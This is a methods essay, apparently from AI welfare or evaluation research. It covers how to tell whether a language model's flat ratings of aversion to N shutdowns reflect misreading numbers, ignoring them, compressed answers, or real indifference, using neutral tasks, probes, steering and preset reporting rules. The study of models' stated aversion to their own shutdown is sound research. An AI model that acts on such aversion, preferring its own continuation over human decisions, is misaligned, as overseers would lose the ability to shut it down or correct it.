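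Twenty hours and 1,200 minutes are the same length of time, but a model that relies on surface cues such as the size of the numeral could easily rate one as worse. If it rates 1,200 minutes as worse, the numeral affected the rating, which is evidence that the model doesn't ignore the number completely. This doesn't show that the model understood how long 1,200 minutes is.

A further control compares equal ratios at different sizes, such as 2 to 20 shutdowns and 20,000 to 200,000. If answers follow k × N^ρ, both steps multiply the answer by 10^ρ. A model that has trouble only with long numerals should show a smaller increase from 20,000 to 200,000. But a model that reads every numeral correctly could show the same pattern if it regards 20,000 shutdowns as close to the worst possible outcome, or if its ratings have reached the end of the scale. The comparison is therefore useful mainly when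 the model also does a neutral task with the same four numbers. If the neutral answers rise by the same factor at both sizes and only the aversion levels off, trouble with long numerals is not the cause.

### A neutral task with the same numbers

A neutral comparison task is the most useful of the eight controls because it tests reading and answering together. It has no welfare content, and its correct answer is known to grow with the number.

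Suppose a model states how many minutes of dull work it would accept to avoid N shutdowns, with N running from 20 to 20,000. Its answers rise with an elasticity (the exponent ρ) of 0.2, so 1 percent more shutdowns raises the answer by about 0.2 percent. Over this thousandfold range, the answer grows by a factor of 1,000^0.2, or about 4.

For the neutral task, the model states how many minutes one person would need to read N three-page letters. The elasticity should be 1 whatever reading speed the model assumes, because twice as many letters take twice as long. Valuing plays no part in this task. So if the model reads the numbers and gives its answers equally well in both tasks, dividing one slope by the other leaves

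aversion slope / neutral slope = valuing × (use in the aversion task / use in the neutral task)

If the neutral elasticity is 0.95, the ratio is 0.2/0.95, or 0.21, and the model's neutral answers grew about 700-fold over the range. The model can therefore read these numerals and express large differences in this format, so misreading is a poor explanation for why its aversion to shutdowns grows so little with their number. Either the model didn't use the number when the question was about shutdowns, or it gives additional shutdowns little weight.

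If the neutral elasticity is 0.25, the ratio is 0.2/0.25, or 0.8, so nearly all of the flatness could come from reading or answering. The scope test is then uninformative. The high ratio isn't evidence that the model values shutdowns almost in proportion to their number, because the neutral task may be flat for a reason specific to that task.

Sampling error makes the contrast sharper. Say the researcher uses 20 wordings at each of the four sizes, and the answers typically miss the fitted line by a factor of two, which is 0.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The standard error of each slope is then

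0.3 / √(20 × 5) = 0.03

where 5 is the sum of the squared distances of the four sizes from their mean on that scale. Each slope is known to within about 0.06. At the edges of those ranges, the ratio lies between 0.14 and 0.29 in the first case and between 0.45 and 1.4 in the second. The second range includes a model that values every shutdown equally.

The example requires an answer with no fixed upper limit. On a scale from 1 to 10, the highest rating is ten times the lowest. The elasticity over a thousandfold range therefore cannot exceed log(10)/log(1,000), or one third, however well the model understands the numbers. Researchers who use such a scale should instead compare how many points the ratings rise in each task.

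A neutral task can mislead if the model can pass it by copying. If the task asked how many sheets of paper N one-page letters take, the model could repeat N, as GPT-5 nano often did with sums of money, and be correct. The three-page letters make copying easy to spot because the correct answer is no longer N. A bigger weakness is that the neutral question asks for a quantity, so the model can hardly ignore the number, whereas it can answer in general terms when asked how bad something is.

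The early informal test of GPT-3.5 was closer to a neutral task than to a preference test. *Does Chat GPT display scope insensitivity* asked what share of revenue a company should spend on a problem that causes X percent of its workforce to lose a day of work a week. It used this question to avoid asking about the model's own preferences. The loss grows in proportion to X, so indifference is a poor explanation for flat answers, which suggest instead that the model had trouble using the number or choosing a reasonable share of revenue.

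Researchers can also estimate preferences and errors in one statistical model. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this for games in which a language model's own payoff conflicts with other people's payoffs or with the environment. Its formulas account for short-sighted planning, repeated moves and random lapses, so that these errors aren't mistaken for preferences. They have no term for misreading a number, but researchers could estimate one from a neutral task.

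### Changing how the model answers

The researcher can test the effect of written reasoning by asking the same question twice, once letting the model reason before it answers and once requiring only a number. Misreading and non-use both predict a steeper curve when the model can reason first, while indifference predicts no change. Response compression predicts a smaller change, although the model may invent reference points as it writes.

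The researcher should compare slopes, not the size of the answers. In an earlier round of their study, Alexander and Kling asked for the highest tax a household should accept. Letting the models reason first multiplied Claude Haiku 4.5's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3. Such a change can leave sensitivity to scope the same, because multiplying every answer by 2.8 changes k in the formula but not the slope, ρ.

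Reasoning can also lead a model to ratings that don't reflect a preference. It may recall that more suffering is worse and apply the rule, or it may write that it is an AI without feelings and give a zero at every size. But the written reasoning can also help show whether a model failed to use the number or was indifferent to it. If a model writes that 20,000 is a thousand times 20, adds that being shut down does it no harm however often it happens, and rates both the same, it has considered the number and given it no weight. The written reasons may not be the real cause of the rating, so this is stronger evidence if the model gives the same reason under many wordings.

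Reference points on the answer scale address response compression. The researcher tells the model what some of the points mean, for example that 3 is as bad as an hour of dull work and 8 is as bad as permanent deletion. If the ratings were flat only because the model didn't know how to use the scale, they should spread out. If the model misreads the number or is indifferent to larger stakes, they should stay flat. The prediction for non-use is less clear, because a more detailed question may lead the model to pay more attention to the number.

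The reference points should use outcomes other than the one being tested. If the prompt explains that 1 means one shutdown and 10 means 100,000, the model can place 20,000 between them even if it is indifferent to shutdowns. Even reference points that name no amounts may change the model's evaluation of the outcome, just as learning the range of an exam's scores changed students' opinions of an applicant.

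### Stakes without numerals

The researcher can list or repeat the outcome instead of using a numeral. For example, "You will be shut down on Monday, on Wednesday and on Friday" describes three shutdowns. If the model misreads numerals, its ratings should rise more steeply with the length of the list than they did with the written number. If it compresses its responses or is indifferent, its ratings should be flat in both cases. A list also makes the amount harder to overlook, so it may correct a failure to use the amount.

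Models can also miscount long lists. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured how many identical items 205 models could count. In every measurement that reached a limit, accuracy collapsed at some length, with a median of 50 items and a maximum of 627. Reasoning did not raise the median. Changing only the separator, from a comma to a section sign, cut one model's limit from 89 items to 19. Beyond the limit, some answers were wrong by exactly 100, which would be a large error for a list of 150 shutdowns.

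Short lists are safer, though older models miscounted even these. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models lists of 3 to 15 items. On lists of common words, accuracy ranged from about 30 to 89 percent. When the models were wrong, a probe could still recover the true count 85 to 96 percent of the time, much as probes had recovered magnitudes that models failed to report. Some of the models often gave an even number close to the correct odd one, which would hardly affect a scope test. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that newer Qwen models, except the smallest, count up to 20 items almost perfectly. Lists of 2 to 20 outcomes should therefore work for many current models, but they cover only a tenfold range.

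A small 2026 experiment with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 tested whether preferences add up. The models chose between tasks such as writing a short poem, designing a water filter or planning the sabotage of nuclear plants, and then between sequences of two tasks. The experimenter fitted a rating to every option, with "do nothing" set at zero. The rating of a sequence correlated with the sum of its two tasks' ratings, though far from perfectly.

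This correlation would appear whether the model adds its likes and dislikes or averages them, because the average of two ratings is half their sum. The slope would be 1 for adding and 0.5 for averaging, but it may not reliably distinguish them. The scale of the fitted ratings depends on how consistently the model chooses, which may differ between single tasks and sequences. A better test would repeat a disliked task, since a model that averages would rate doing it twice as no worse than doing it once.

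Claude Haiku 4.5 also rated many single tasks above doing nothing but rated sequences of the same tasks below it. Adding or averaging two positive ratings can't give a negative one. Perhaps the extra work itself lowered the ratings, which would be a response to quantity. But the single tasks and the sequences came from separate experiments, and in this study even the answer format changed the ratings, so differences between the experiments might also explain the result.

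### Probes and interventions

With an open model, a researcher can fit two probes to the network's internal activations, one for the size of the number and one for how much the model favours an outcome. The researcher then checks which probe's output rises with the stake.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) built a probe of the second kind from two models' choices between tasks. On tasks left out of the fitting, its predictions correlated at 0.87 with the fitted utilities of Google's Gemma 3 27B and at 0.94 with those of Qwen 3.5 122B. They also added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Depending on the sign and strength of the change, Gemma chose the first task from about 1 to 99 percent of the time. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. They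 studied kinds of tasks and not amounts, so it is unknown whether the probe's reading would be higher for 20,000 shutdowns than for 20.

If a model misreads the numbers, the probe reading for size should stay flat as the stakes grow. With response compression, the readings for size and value should both rise while the model's rating doesn't. If the model registers the size but doesn't use it, or is indifferent to it, the size reading should rise and the value reading should stay flat, so the two probes cannot separate non-use from indifference.

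If changing the numeral in the prompt from "20" to "20,000" doesn't change the model's rating, swapping the corresponding activations is unlikely to reveal much. A more useful intervention is to find a direction in the activations that changes the model's answers in the neutral task and apply it to the question about shutdowns. If the rating changes, the written number probably wasn't producing the right magnitude in that question. If it doesn't, the failure probably occurs at a later step. Shifting the activations along the value direction tests the last step. If the rating shifts with them, the model can express a change in value on that scale.

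A failed intervention is weak evidence, partly because the best direction for reading a quantity may not be the best for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains why with the case of two classes, such as small and large numbers. If Δ is the difference between their average activations and Σ describes how activations vary within each class, the best weights for a linear probe are

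w = Σ⁻¹Δ

These weights, w, discount directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons, so w generally points in a different direction from Δ, the actual difference in the activations.

Where the intervention is made also matters. When Dai and Fan edited the readable count at the last token of the prompt in six open models, the answers almost never changed. Shifting the count across the listed items in the middle layers changed the answers of three of the models. Gilg and colleagues found that steering worked best at layer 23 of Gemma, while their probe generalised best at layer 32. Cacioli had found a similar mismatch for numbers in Llama. Results may also not carry over to other models. Ait Hou and colleagues found an adjustment that corrected 20 to 25 percent of certain counting errors in two Qwen models but only 5.5 percent in Gemma 2 27B.

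### What each explanation predicts

| Control | Misreading | Non-use | Response compression | Indifference to scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension question, same answer length | Wrong answers | Right answers | Right answers | Right answers |
| Same quantity in other notations or units | Ratings can change | Usually no change | No change | No change |
| Neutral task, same numbers and format | Flat | Steep, unless the model ignores numbers generally | Flat if the scale is the problem | Steep |
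| Equal ratios at small and large sizes | Often a smaller step at large sizes | Flat at both | Smaller step near the end of the scale | Flat at both, or levelling off |
| Written reasoning allowed | Steeper | Steeper | Perhaps a little steeper | No change |
| Reference points on the scale | No change | May become steeper | Steeper | No change |
| Listed or repeated outcomes | Steeper | May become steeper | No change | No change |
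| Probes for size and value | Size flat | Size rises, value flat | Both rise | Size rises, value flat |

Non-use and indifference are the hardest to tell apart. They differ mainly in how the ratings change when something draws the model's attention to the number, but drawing attention to it can by itself produce a slope in the ratings.

### When a control creates the scaling

If a researcher asks whether 20 or 20,000 shutdowns is more and then asks for a rating in the same conversation, the model gives that rating with its earlier answer in context, along with a hint that size matters. Stating that 20,000 is a thousand times 20 is an even stronger hint. A model with no view on how much worse 20,000 shutdowns would be can still give them a higher rating because that answer fits the conversation.

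Earlier ratings also made models' later ratings of money rise much more steeply with the amount. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* suggests that a model's valuation is "constructed at the point of elicitation" rather than looked up from a fixed store. If so, neither the version with help nor the version without it reveals the model's real curve.

Comprehension questions, neutral tasks and ratings therefore belong in separate conversations, with one stake in each. However, a model may read a number correctly in one conversation and misread it in another, so the sentences around the number should be as similar as possible.

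The researcher should also run the scope test with and without help, and report both slopes. If the ratings are flat without help and steep with it, the model can scale its stated aversion but doesn't do so unprompted. Readers need both slopes because the flat one alone could make a false negative look like indifference, and the steep one alone would hide how much the prompt contributed.

A researcher can use an irrelevant number to test how much of the rise in ratings comes from the reference points or instructions to reason. The researcher gives the model the same help, but tells it that it will be shut down once and that the request has ticket number 20, or 20,000, which has no effect on the outcome. If the ratings rise as steeply with the ticket number as with the number of shutdowns, the model is matching its answers to the digits.

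### An order and a rule for inconclusive results

If the controls run in separate conversations, their order doesn't affect the model's answers, but it does affect the cost and can tempt the researcher to stop as soon as a result looks right. The researcher should therefore fix the stakes, wordings and thresholds before the first run. Hung did something similar when comparing question formats. Before collecting data, he committed to reporting a null result if the measured effect fell within the range expected from simulated data with no format effect.

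A sensible order starts with the checks that can end the study early:

1. Run the plain scope test without help, using many wordings and more than two stakes.
2. Run the comprehension questions and the neutral task with the same numbers and answer format. If the neutral task is also flat, change the numbers or the format and start again.
3. Change the notation, compare equal ratios at small and large sizes, and use short lists in place of numerals.
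4. Allow reasoning and add reference points, each on its own and each with the ticket-number check.
5. If the model is open, use probes and interventions to find where the slope disappears.

A report that a model is indifferent to scale should meet three conditions. First, the model answers at least 95 percent of the comprehension questions correctly at the same answer length. Second, the neutral slope is at least three times the aversion slope, even when the low end of the neutral slope's margin of error is compared with the high end of the aversion slope's. Third, aversion stays flat across notations, in short lists, with reasoning and with reference points. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, but setting them in advance matters more than their exact values. In the worked example, a neutral slope of 0.95 meets the second condition, since its low end is 0.89 and the aversion slope's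 high end is 0.26. A neutral slope of 0.25 clearly fails.

If the aversion slope rises with help but the ticket-number slope doesn't, researchers should report that the model is sensitive to scale when prompted. The remaining cases are inconclusive, including those with a flat slope on the neutral task, margins of error too wide to compare the slopes, or frequent refusals. The result is also inconclusive if the model gives one answer to everything about itself, like the zeros that Claude Opus 4.8 returned when Hung asked it to trade one outcome for another. A model trained to reply that way could pass every reading check and still show a flat slope under every form of help, so its results would look exactly like indifference.

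An inconclusive scope test should leave the odds that a model values larger stakes about where they were before.
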